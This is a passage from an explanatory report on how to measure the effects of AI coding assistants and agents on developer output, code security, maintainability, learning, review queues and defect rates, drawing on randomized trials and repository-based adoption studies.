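Some people will ignore the tool, and others will get it before their turn. The firm should still compare everyone assigned to start early with everyone assigned to start late. Suppose 100 developers start early and 100 start late, and the late group averages 10 finished changes a month. In the early group, 60 people use the agent and average 13 changes, while 40 ignore it and average 8.

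| Comparison | Changes per month | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in the early group | 13 and 8 | 63% |
| Users in the early group and the whole late group | 13 and 10 | 30% |
| The whole early group and the whole late group | 11 and 10 | 10% |

Only the last comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment, because the other two single out people who chose to use the agent. The 10% is the effect of offering the agent, which the firm needs to know when deciding whether to buy it for everyone.

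The firm can also estimate the agent's effect on the people who used it. If access made no difference to the 40 who didn't use the agent, all of the early group's 100 extra changes came from the 60 who did. Those users would then have averaged 1.7 more changes than the 11.3 they would have finished without it, a gain of about 15%.

#### Fix the outcome beforehand

Before the trial starts, the firm should write down the main outcome, how long it will measure that outcome, and which teams or people it will exclude. If the tool has no effect and the firm checks 20 unrelated measures afterwards, on average one will appear to show an effect at the usual 95% confidence level.

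Peng (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, did not publicly register the three company experiments on Copilot until October 2024, five months after they had ended. The registration therefore can't rule out that the researchers picked a flattering measure, though it isn't evidence that they did. Exclusions matter too. Cui and colleagues reduced the Microsoft sample from 1,746 people to 1,521, mostly by removing those who weren't software developers. This was sensible, and a firm can decide on the same exclusion in advance.

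The firm should measure the outcome as late in the process as it can. Cost per surviving change would work if it also included the time other teams spend on review and repairs.

The firm should also plan for disruption. Accenture abandoned one experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants, according to jsr6720's *msft accenture and f100 swe walk into a bar*. A reorganization halfway through a team-level trial could ruin it just as easily.

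#### Watch other teams' review queues

Teams in a firm affect one another, which can make a useless tool look good. Suppose the early teams and the late teams each finish 100 changes a week before the trial. The early teams then adopt agents and finish 110. They also open more and longer pull requests, and developers on the late teams review many of them, so the late teams' output falls to 90. The trial would show a gain of 22% (110 ÷ 90), even though the firm still finishes 200 changes a week.

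To limit this, the firm can group teams that review each other's code and draw lots by group, so that linked teams start together. It can also record review hours and waiting times for every team, including those without the new tool. If the late teams' queues grow after the early teams start, the difference between early and late teams overstates the benefit, and the firm should also look at its total output.

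## Randomized trials of code quality and understanding

A developer can finish a task quickly but leave code that is insecure or hard for a colleague to change. Most trials of speed stopped measuring once the code passed its tests or satisfied a reviewer, so they could detect few of these problems. A smaller group of experiments has examined the code itself or what developers understood after working with AI.

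### Can another developer build on the code?

The cost of badly written code often falls on the next person to work on it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, therefore had one set of developers hand their work to another. About 95% of the 151 participants were professional developers. The experiment had two phases:

1. Developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 76 working solutions, 39 with AI and 37 without.
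2. New developers each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 75 who succeeded, 40 had received AI-assisted code and 35 had not.

The researchers recorded how long the second developer took and how productive that person felt. They also measured test coverage (the share of lines of code that automated tests run) and CodeHealth (a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to understand).

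| Measure in the second phase | AI-assisted code | Other code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect on maintainability, but it can't rule out a moderate one in either direction.

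A second analysis, which adjusted for the original developer's skill and AI habits, found that CodeHealth was slightly higher, by 0.10 points (interval 0.02 to 0.19), when a habitual AI user had written the original code with AI. The difference between having an advanced Java developer and a beginner as the original developer was larger, at 0.16 points in favor of the advanced developer.

Despite their similar averages, the two groups also introduced different kinds of fault. People extending AI-assisted code made an already complex block of code worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for the other group. But they were less likely to introduce clumsy ways of passing basic values around (8% compared with 26%).

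The researchers randomized who received each solution but not who used AI to write it, which is the study's main weakness. Participants in the first phase worked the way they preferred, and those without AI included more advanced Java developers. Borg and colleagues adjusted for this, but the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. The same problem affects the finding that first-phase participants with AI had a 30.7% shorter median time. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the recorded times are their own estimates.

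The developers used tools from late 2024, and none gave an autonomous agent the whole task. Even so, four developers with AI each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The largest submission had almost 11,000 lines, though about 90% of these were comments, tests and a library. Agents can routinely produce that much code, and Borg and colleagues worry more about bloated codebases than about the quality of individual files.

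Dozens of developers may work on long-lived code. A single handover in a recipe application can't show duplication that builds up over years, which is easier to detect in studies of projects after they adopt AI. But the next developer on a professional team will probably have an agent too, and might cope with untidy code more easily than these participants did.

### Is the code secure?

*Echoes of AI* did not test security. The best-known experiment that did is now history. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, randomly gave 33 of 47 participants an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Most participants were students, and only 15% wrote code professionally. On four of the five tasks analysed, those with AI were less likely to write a fully secure answer:

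| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so others can verify the sender | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the fifth task, in the language C, were mixed. The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for 7 percentage points. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056). The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant was harmful than its fame suggests.

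Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how secure their answers were. On every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with AI, people who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure ones. On the folder task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively. One participant submitted the AI's code for signing messages after testing that it worked, but the tests did not check whether it was secure.

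Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of secure answers needed significant edits to the AI's output. A dashboard that rewarded people for accepting suggestions unchanged would have discouraged those edits.

#### Experiments with newer assistants

More recent experiments have found neither that AI makes code less secure nor that it helps much. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional developers. Each did two Java tasks, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to let an application read a user's unread-message count from Gmail. The researchers randomized the order and which task came with Copilot.

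Copilot made the code more likely to work but did not significantly improve its security. Participants knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their instructions to Copilot. Many didn't realize that their finished code was insecure, which repeats the earlier finding of false confidence, this time among professionals using a better model. Mousavi and colleagues later tried instructions that asked for security, and these corrected some but not all of the faults.

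A larger experiment also found no significant difference. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned freelance developers to build the registration and login functions of a web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, then checked the code for five common types of weakness. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and Gemini couldn't fully make up for a lack of experience.

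The final sample was 159 people, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. The researchers had excluded 30 others for using the wrong tools, including 14 from the free Gemini group and 7 from the group without AI. If those people were less careful than average, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

These experiments gave everyone the same task, so they couldn't measure whether a team that ships more features with AI also ships more weaknesses in total.

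#### Experiments with agents

The newest evidence on agents comes mainly from tests without human participants. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents carry weaknesses from existing code into the code they add. In the experiments, the surrounding code was either secure or insecure, and the finished web applications were attacked to check whether the weaknesses were real. The experiments also included larger projects in C and C++.

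This is more relevant to long-lived code than the experiments with short, self-contained tasks are. An old codebase may contain hundreds of examples of an unsafe coding practice, and an agent that copies the existing code could repeat them faster than a person would. A firm that tests an agent only on new projects would miss this risk.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) compares 400 complete web applications that two agent tools built with and without security instructions. It treats a drop in weaknesses reported by an automated scanner as unsurprising. Adding such instructions takes little effort, so firms have little reason not to. But scanner findings are a proxy, since a scanner can report only the weaknesses it is built to detect.

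These tests measure what an agent produces before a person has reviewed it. A reviewer on a professional team might catch a copied weakness, or might approve it because it looks like the rest of the code. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to randomize real teams' use of agents and then examine the merged code.

### Do developers understand what they built?

Reviewers can catch such faults only if they understand the code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help impairs that understanding. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, but the assistant was a chat tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

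The 52 participants used Python regularly, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. A random half was also allowed to ask the AI assistant, which could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

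The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* puts the averages at around 50% with AI and 65% without. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill developers need to work out why an agent's code fails. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this practice helped the group without AI learn more.

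AI saved little time in return. People took about 23 minutes with it and 25 without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, because four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI did. Some participants also spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the AI.

#### Ways of using the assistant

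Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants with AI into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
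| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did as well as the average person without AI, and took slightly less time. People could also learn when AI wrote the code, provided they then worked to understand it. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

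The patterns are a promising guide to training, but they don't establish that changing habits would raise anyone's score. The trial randomized access to AI, not how people used it, and curious or knowledgeable developers may ask better questions anyway. The highest score also comes from only two people.

Unlike the participants in the security experiments, these participants seem to have noticed the problem. Those with AI reported learning less, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. A survey question about learning may therefore be more useful than one about code security.

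#### How far the result carries over

The trial tested how well developers learned something new, so it doesn't show that they lose skills they already have. Participants received a flat fee and didn't need to know Trio for a job afterwards, so they had less reason to ask for explanations than an engineer who is on call when the code fails.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they require even less participation. *(Im)Paired Programming* reports harm to understanding, which is consistent with this expectation. But agents can explain a codebase in detail, so the effect may depend on whether a team makes time to ask.

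The quiz is a proxy for what a firm cares about, which is whether developers catch faults in AI-written code. The trial did not test whether people with lower scores missed more faults. A professional team also has other safeguards, such as automated tests and colleagues who know the library, though those colleagues are less help if they learned it the same way.

### Why short trials miss slow harm

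Lost understanding builds up gradually. Suppose a team understands 80% of its codebase and replaces 5% of the code each month. Before adopting agents, it understood 80% of the new code as well, so the overall share stayed the same. With agents, it understands only 50% of the new code. After *n* months, the share it understands is

50% + 30% × 0.95ⁿ.

That is 78.5% after one month, 66% after a year and 59% after two years. A one-month trial would have to detect a drop of 1.5 percentage points, which is far too small for most trials. During that month, the team would also still rely on what it learned before the agents arrived, so its work might look as good as before.

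A gap in a developer's understanding may do no damage until an unusual failure occurs and the agent can't find the cause. Someone other than the developer who saved time by skipping the explanation may then have to repair the system, so a trial that follows only the original developer would miss the harm.

Running the same trials for longer is difficult. METR had trouble finding developers willing to do even half of their tasks without AI, so few would accept a year without it. The tools would also change several times in that year.

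In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, without a control group. Participants consistently felt more productive, but reported that mental effort and the ability to concentrate without interruption had got worse. Most also said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly towards checking. A single session can't record such a trend, but the survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure whether participants had become better or worse at checking.

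*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the general problem that usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they could do the work alone, while experiments can test this only for small groups in narrow settings. Fan says current measurements can't settle whether AI has eroded skills across the population. Fan proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to tests of what they can do independently, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

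A firm could adapt this without taking AI away from anyone. It could test all its developers at the start, then randomly choose half of its teams to spend ten minutes questioning the agent about each substantial change before merging it. Six months later, developers in both halves would search, without AI, for errors deliberately planted in code their own team had recently merged. The firm would need to supervise that test, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

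## Adoption studies that follow code to release

Most trials end when a developer finishes a task, but customers benefit only if the code passes review and reaches them. Adoption studies can follow code further because they use the records that developers and firms leave as they work, often covering many months. Researchers don't assign the AI at random in these studies, so the results depend on how well they choose a comparison group.

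### What the comparison assumes

These studies use difference-in-differences, so they assume that adopters and the comparison group would have followed the same trend without AI. The groups can start at different levels, for example if an adopter has always written twice as much code as the comparison developer. But the assumption fails if a developer adopts AI because a big project is about to start, since their output would have risen anyway.

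The assumption is more believable if the two groups followed the same trend before adoption, which researchers can check. But the check can't detect a project that starts in the same week as AI adoption.

Data from GitClear, a code-analytics company, show how much the choice of comparison matters. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that daily AI users in 2025 produced about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had a year earlier. Osmani takes this to mean that AI generates four times the code for about a tenth more value. A simpler explanation is that most daily users were already producing far more than non-users. GitClear's Bill Harding attributes part of the 12% to selection as well, because stronger developers were more likely to be in the AI group.

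### Three generations of tools on GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant platform for hosting code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, as in the original Copilot; interactive agents, which a developer supervises in real time; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request. Microsoft gave them confidential data on Copilot use. For other tools, they looked for traces in public code, such as a developer's first change to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Claude Code.

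The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. For someone who started using Claude Code in June 2025, the match might be a developer who submitted a pull request on the same date in June 2024. They compared how each person's output changed over the following 30 weeks.

The study matched AI users in 2025 with developers from 2024 because many developers who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, which would have made the gains look too small. Each match also had to have submitted a pull request, to account for people often trying new tools when they are busy. However, if developers' output grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 for some other reason, the method would count the difference as an effect of AI. The matches for agent users could also have been using older AI tools in 2024, so the results don't show the effect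 of using agents compared with using no AI.

The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a packaged, numbered version of the software.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
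| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

Commits rose by 180% in total, projects by 50%, and releases by 30%. A firm that used commits to estimate how much more software it shipped would have overestimated its gain sixfold, and one that used lines of code would have been much further off.

#### How to read the 180%

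The totals add up three separate estimates, so no single group of developers showed a 180% gain. The total for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, because they can't publish a release by themselves. Without those agents, the totals are 145% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

The percentages are averages across people, not changes in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The distinction matters because less active developers had larger percentage gains. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who averaged less than one commit every two weeks. They rose by 62% in the most active quarter, who averaged about 21 a week. For the most active quarter, the gains from the three generations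 add up to about 90%, which is probably a better guide for a firm with full-time developers.

The gap between commits and releases could also come partly from who was counted. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage gain in releases only for developers who had published at least one release shortly before adoption. That left 2,800 Claude Code adopters, compared with 17,346 for commits. But they found the same shrinking pattern when they analysed developers grouped by their earlier activity, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

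Results varied widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters. The increases for GitHub's interactive agent (about 1%) and Codex (0%) were indistinguishable from no effect. Claude Code may be better at helping people ship software, or it may have attracted developers who were more likely to ship.

#### Checks on selection

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people simply adopt tools during busy periods by applying the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting gain in commits. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, showed a 23% gain. Docker may make people more productive, but even if the whole 23% came from selection, selection of that size would explain only about a fifth of the 109% gain from interactive agents. The gain in releases is smaller, so the same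 bias would matter more there, though Demirer and colleagues report that the non-AI products had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every stage.

The autocomplete results are also compatible with the randomized company experiments on Copilot, which found a 26% gain with a wide confidence interval. Demirer and colleagues compare that figure with the 36% gain in commits from their adoption study. But the experiments mainly counted pull requests, and the adoption study found only an 11% gain in those.

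A bigger limitation is that the outcome data cover only public projects. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, the researchers' method identified 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. It captured 73% of the identified users' activity with the agent, so it describes them fairly well, but it missed everyone who used the agent only on private code. Private company projects often require reviews and security checks, so AI could have quite different effects there.

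### More apps, but no more use

A release is closer to the customer than a commit, but people may never use it. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google's Android store, new apps recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000 after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

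If people had used the extra apps, total use of each month's new apps should have risen too. Demirer and colleagues measured use over each app's first three months, by ratings for iPhone apps and by downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions. Total use was roughly flat on the two phone stores and fell on Chrome, where it had already been falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

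Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that this rules out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited consumers. Most people never rate an app, so one with fewer than 10 ratings might have hundreds of satisfied users. A good app may also need more than three months to find an audience, especially if it competes with twice as many newcomers. The data do show that publishing more apps didn't quickly lead to more use. Software that a firm builds for its own staff doesn't appear in these stores.

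### Why more code may produce few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues use a model to explain the shrinking gains. In it, every stage of production combines the previous stage's output with new effort. Lines of code become files, files become commits, and so on up to releases. At each stage, someone has to review the work, fit it together or decide what to do with it.

The benefit of extra code depends on how easily it can replace that effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is high, more code can make up for a shortage of review. When it is close to zero, code and review are like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate a low elasticity of 0.25.

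#### A worked case

Consider a single stage that gives equal weight to code and human effort. If code rises by a factor *A* and human effort by a factor *H*, output rises by a factor of

(½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Suppose AI increases the amount of code by 180%, so *A* is 2.8, and human effort stays the same, so *H* is 1. Then *A*⁻³ is about 0.046, and the average of 0.046 and 1 is 0.523. Raising 0.523 to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so output rises by 24%.

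| Amount of code | Human effort | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as much | Unchanged | 24.1% |
| 5.6 times as much | Unchanged | 25.8% |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 26.0% |
| 2.8 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 80.2% |

As the amount of code grows, *A*⁻³ approaches zero and the gain approaches a ceiling of 26%, so doubling the code again adds less than two percentage points. Adding 50% more human effort more than triples the gain. In this example, a manager would do far better to pay for more review than for more tokens.

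#### The fitted model

The equal weights are only for illustration. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to their autocomplete results and got a weight of about 0.75 for the output of the previous stage and 0.25 for human effort. With those weights, the gain from one stage is capped at 59%. But code passes through five more stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. A tool that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by less than 10%.

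The fitted model reproduces the autocomplete results fairly well. Starting from the measured gain in lines of code, it gives gains of about 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured). But the researchers chose two parameters to fit five results, so the match is not strong evidence that the model is right. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, roughly twice the ceiling for a tool that only writes code. This would make sense if the agents also help with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer.

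The model makes the important simplifying assumption that people don't move their effort between stages. In practice, a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing, and the last row of the table shows how much that could help. The ceiling also disappears if AI can do the later work without human effort.

The model also assumes that human effort is the bottleneck, which the GitHub data don't test directly. Agents may write longer code for the same feature, which would add lines of code without adding releases. Developers may also use AI for experiments they never meant to publish. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as direct evidence of a bottleneck, but watching what happens during review would provide stronger evidence.

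### The review bottleneck in 718 firms

Chen and Stratton had data on code review. Their records cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms they studied are Jellyfish customers, so most of the work is private company software, which the GitHub study couldn't cover.

| Measure | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
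|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Tasks completed and deployed | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |
| Whole projects or features completed | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton measured the effect of adopting a tool across a whole firm, including employees who rarely used it.

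The effect of agents on completed tasks was not distinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12% but not a smaller one. The headline of Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) is therefore stronger than the study's evidence. In the equal-weights example above, 23% more pull requests would raise output by about 9%, which the data don't rule out. For a firm with thousands of engineers, a gain of that size could easily be worth the cost of the agents.

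Counting tasks could also miss a gain if agents led firms to take on bigger ones. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that tasks had grown. The predictions don't measure a task's value to customers.

A firm could also benefit by producing the same amount with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff after firms adopted agents, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm that kept its output steady with 10% fewer engineers would be noticeably more productive, and the study might not have detected it.

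#### What happened during review

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, from the French programming site Developpez.com, reports that review time rose 49% and requests for revision almost doubled.

Longer pull requests probably explain only a little of the 49% increase in review time. If lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, the average pull request grew by only about 6%. The code may have needed more correction, the developers who submitted it may have understood it less well, or reviewers may have been more suspicious of it. Review time can also include waiting for a reviewer, so part of the increase could come from longer waits.

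Review can quickly become a bottleneck. Suppose a firm's reviewers have 100 hours a week and review 100 pull requests at an hour each. Agents then raise the number of pull requests to 123 a week. If each review still takes an hour, the backlog grows by 23 every week. If each takes an hour and a quarter, the reviewers can finish only 80, so the firm merges less than it did before. Reviewing all 123 would then take 54% more time than the reviewers have.

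The firm could hire reviewers, move developers from writing to reviewing, or find ways to make the code easier to check. It could also tell reviewers to spend 49 minutes on each pull request, which would clear the queue at once. Releases would increase and every delivery measure would improve until errors the reviewers missed caused failures. Longer reviews delay releases, but they may also be a sign that people are still checking the work, and a firm that only tries to shorten reviews could lose that protection.

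In its summary of a preliminary version of the research, covering 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. The August 2026 version, however, attributes the review bottleneck partly to the quality of AI-assisted code. Both findings can be true if reviewers catch the extra problems before release. But revision requests record reviewers' objections, not faults that reached customers, so the review data can't show how safe the released software was.

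### Cursor in open-source projects

Code that passes review can still make later work harder. He, Miller and colleagues (*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, 2025) studied this in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 projects containing Cursor configuration files and dated each project's adoption by its first such file. They matched these with 1,380 projects without Cursor, based on programming language and how their activity had changed over the previous six months and earlier.

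Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors and about 200 commits. They adopted AI between January 2024 and March 2025, and the researchers measured each project every month until August 2025.

The speed gain was large but short-lived. In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. The gain in commits fell to about 15% in the second month, and after that neither measure was significantly higher than expected.

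The effects on the code itself lasted. He and colleagues used SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it, to count possible faults and to score how hard the code is to follow. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, the results were:

| Measure | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings about possible faults | +30% |
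| Code complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated code | +7%, not significant |

A manager who checked only after one month would have seen a large gain in speed and missed that, by six months, the pace was roughly what it had been before and the code was more complicated.

#### Why the speed gain faded

He et al. suggest that the added complexity slowed later work. Their statistical model supports this in part, since projects with more complex code or more warnings tended to add fewer lines the following month. But by their own estimate, complexity would have had to increase by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel out the speed gain from Cursor, and the actual increases were far smaller.

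The researchers think that many developers probably tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and stopped using it. The speed gain continued in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people are also more likely to edit configuration files in months when they are working hard on a project. An employer that trains people and requires them to keep using the tool might get a longer-lasting gain, or might just keep them using a tool that doesn't help.

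#### Does more complexity mean worse software?

Most of the extra warnings seem to come from having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for each project's size and earlier trends, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. More code also means more maintenance for a firm, even when each line is as good as before.

The results are evidence of a growing risk, not of more failures, because neither measure tracks outcomes. SonarQube raises some false alarms and can't detect a feature that runs without errors but calculates the wrong price. The complexity score estimates how hard code is for a person to understand, which may matter less if agents do most of the maintenance.

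The comparison may also understate the effects. A configuration file shows only that someone on the project tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. When He and colleagues looked only at projects where Cursor users had made at least 80% of the commits, warnings and complexity rose more.

Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, found that organizations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent was introduced, according to Plushcap, a site that summarizes company blog posts. More experienced developers were more likely to accept the agent's code, perhaps because they planned their requests better. The 39% figure doesn't measure how much of that work lasted. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, said on the company's blog that there is not yet a single definitive measure of AI's economic impact on software engineering, LeadDev reports.

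### Whether newer models remove the bottleneck

All these studies describe older tools. The Cursor data end in August 2025, and the data on GitHub developers and on the 718 firms end in March 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, and evidence suggests that this affects the results. Demirer and colleagues separately examined people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These users' gain in commits fell after the initial excitement, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of Copilot, whose model stayed the same throughout the study, showed no such rise, so better models are a more likely explanation than practice with the tool.

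The effect of better models on releases is harder to predict. They could lengthen the review queue by producing even more code for the same number of reviewers. They could also write code that needs less correction, or take over some of the review. Osmani reports that an agent already takes part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub.

The available accounts from 2026 suggest that the bottleneck has moved but not disappeared. In June, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, but that verification, review and security now did. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports this alongside data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests and builds. Across 28 million runs, developers were very active on separate copies of the code, but the flow of changes into the main version was flat or falling.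 Fung's team has better access to new models than almost anyone, so its experience gives reason to doubt that better models alone will soon remove the bottleneck at other firms.

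## Defects and rework in repository data

A change can pass review, reach customers and still be wrong. Two kinds of record help an organization find out how often this happens. The version-control system stores every commit, including those that repair earlier ones, and the ticket system stores the bugs that people report. Researchers and firms use these records for several measures:

| Measure | How people count it | Main weakness |
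|---|---|---|
| Code churn | Share of code changed or deleted soon after someone wrote it, often within two weeks | Includes healthy rewriting |
| Reverts | Changes that undo an earlier change | Leaves out faults that a team repairs with new code |
| Follow-up fixes | Later fixes to the same files | Includes fixes for unrelated faults |
| Bugs per change | Bug tickets divided by merged changes | Depends on people reporting and labelling bugs correctly |
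| Revisions per pull request | Rounds of correction before the merge | Counts faults that reviewers caught, not those they missed |

Churn was a useful warning sign before AI. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites older research in which it predicted how many defects software had. But a developer who ships a rough version and improves it after hearing from customers can produce the same churn as one who repairs a mistake.

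Copied libraries and automatically generated files distort line counts further, because a project can replace thousands of their lines in one update. In the 215 open-source projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, 30% of human-written lines were later modified when such files were excluded, and 50% when they were included. The share for agent-written lines was 23% either way, because few of those lines were in such files.

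Reverts are an imperfect proxy for defects, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes. Teams also revert working code when they redesign something, and some teams rarely revert anything, repairing faults with a new change instead.

Counting those repairs requires matching each fix to the change that caused the fault. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) did this for 4,505 agent-written pull requests merged into popular open-source projects. They first looked for any fix merged within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. By that rule, 22.9% of the pull requests needed a fix. They then used an AI model, which they had checked against human judgements, to decide whether each later change repaired the earlier one, and the share fell to 4.5%. Relying on shared files alone would have overestimated follow-up fixes fivefold, though the stricter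 count still misses repairs made in other files or after the 30 days.

Bug tickets have a similar problem. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of five projects in which 33.8% of bug reports were misclassified.

### Choosing the denominator

Even a perfect count of failures can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the failure rate or the total is compared. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in a quarter and 5% of them fail (50 failures). After adopting agents, it merges 1,800 changes and 4% fail (72 failures).

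Suppose also that the team has 20 developers throughout, its average change grows from 100 lines to 150, and it delivers 120 features instead of 100.

| Question | Failures per | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much failure do customers face? | Quarter | 50 | 72 | +44% |
| How much repair work does each developer have? | Developer | 2.5 | 3.6 | +44% |
| How much failure comes with each new feature? | Feature | 0.50 | 0.60 | +20% |
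| How risky is the next change? | 100 changes | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| How error-prone is the code? | 1,000 changed lines | 0.50 | 0.27 | −47% |

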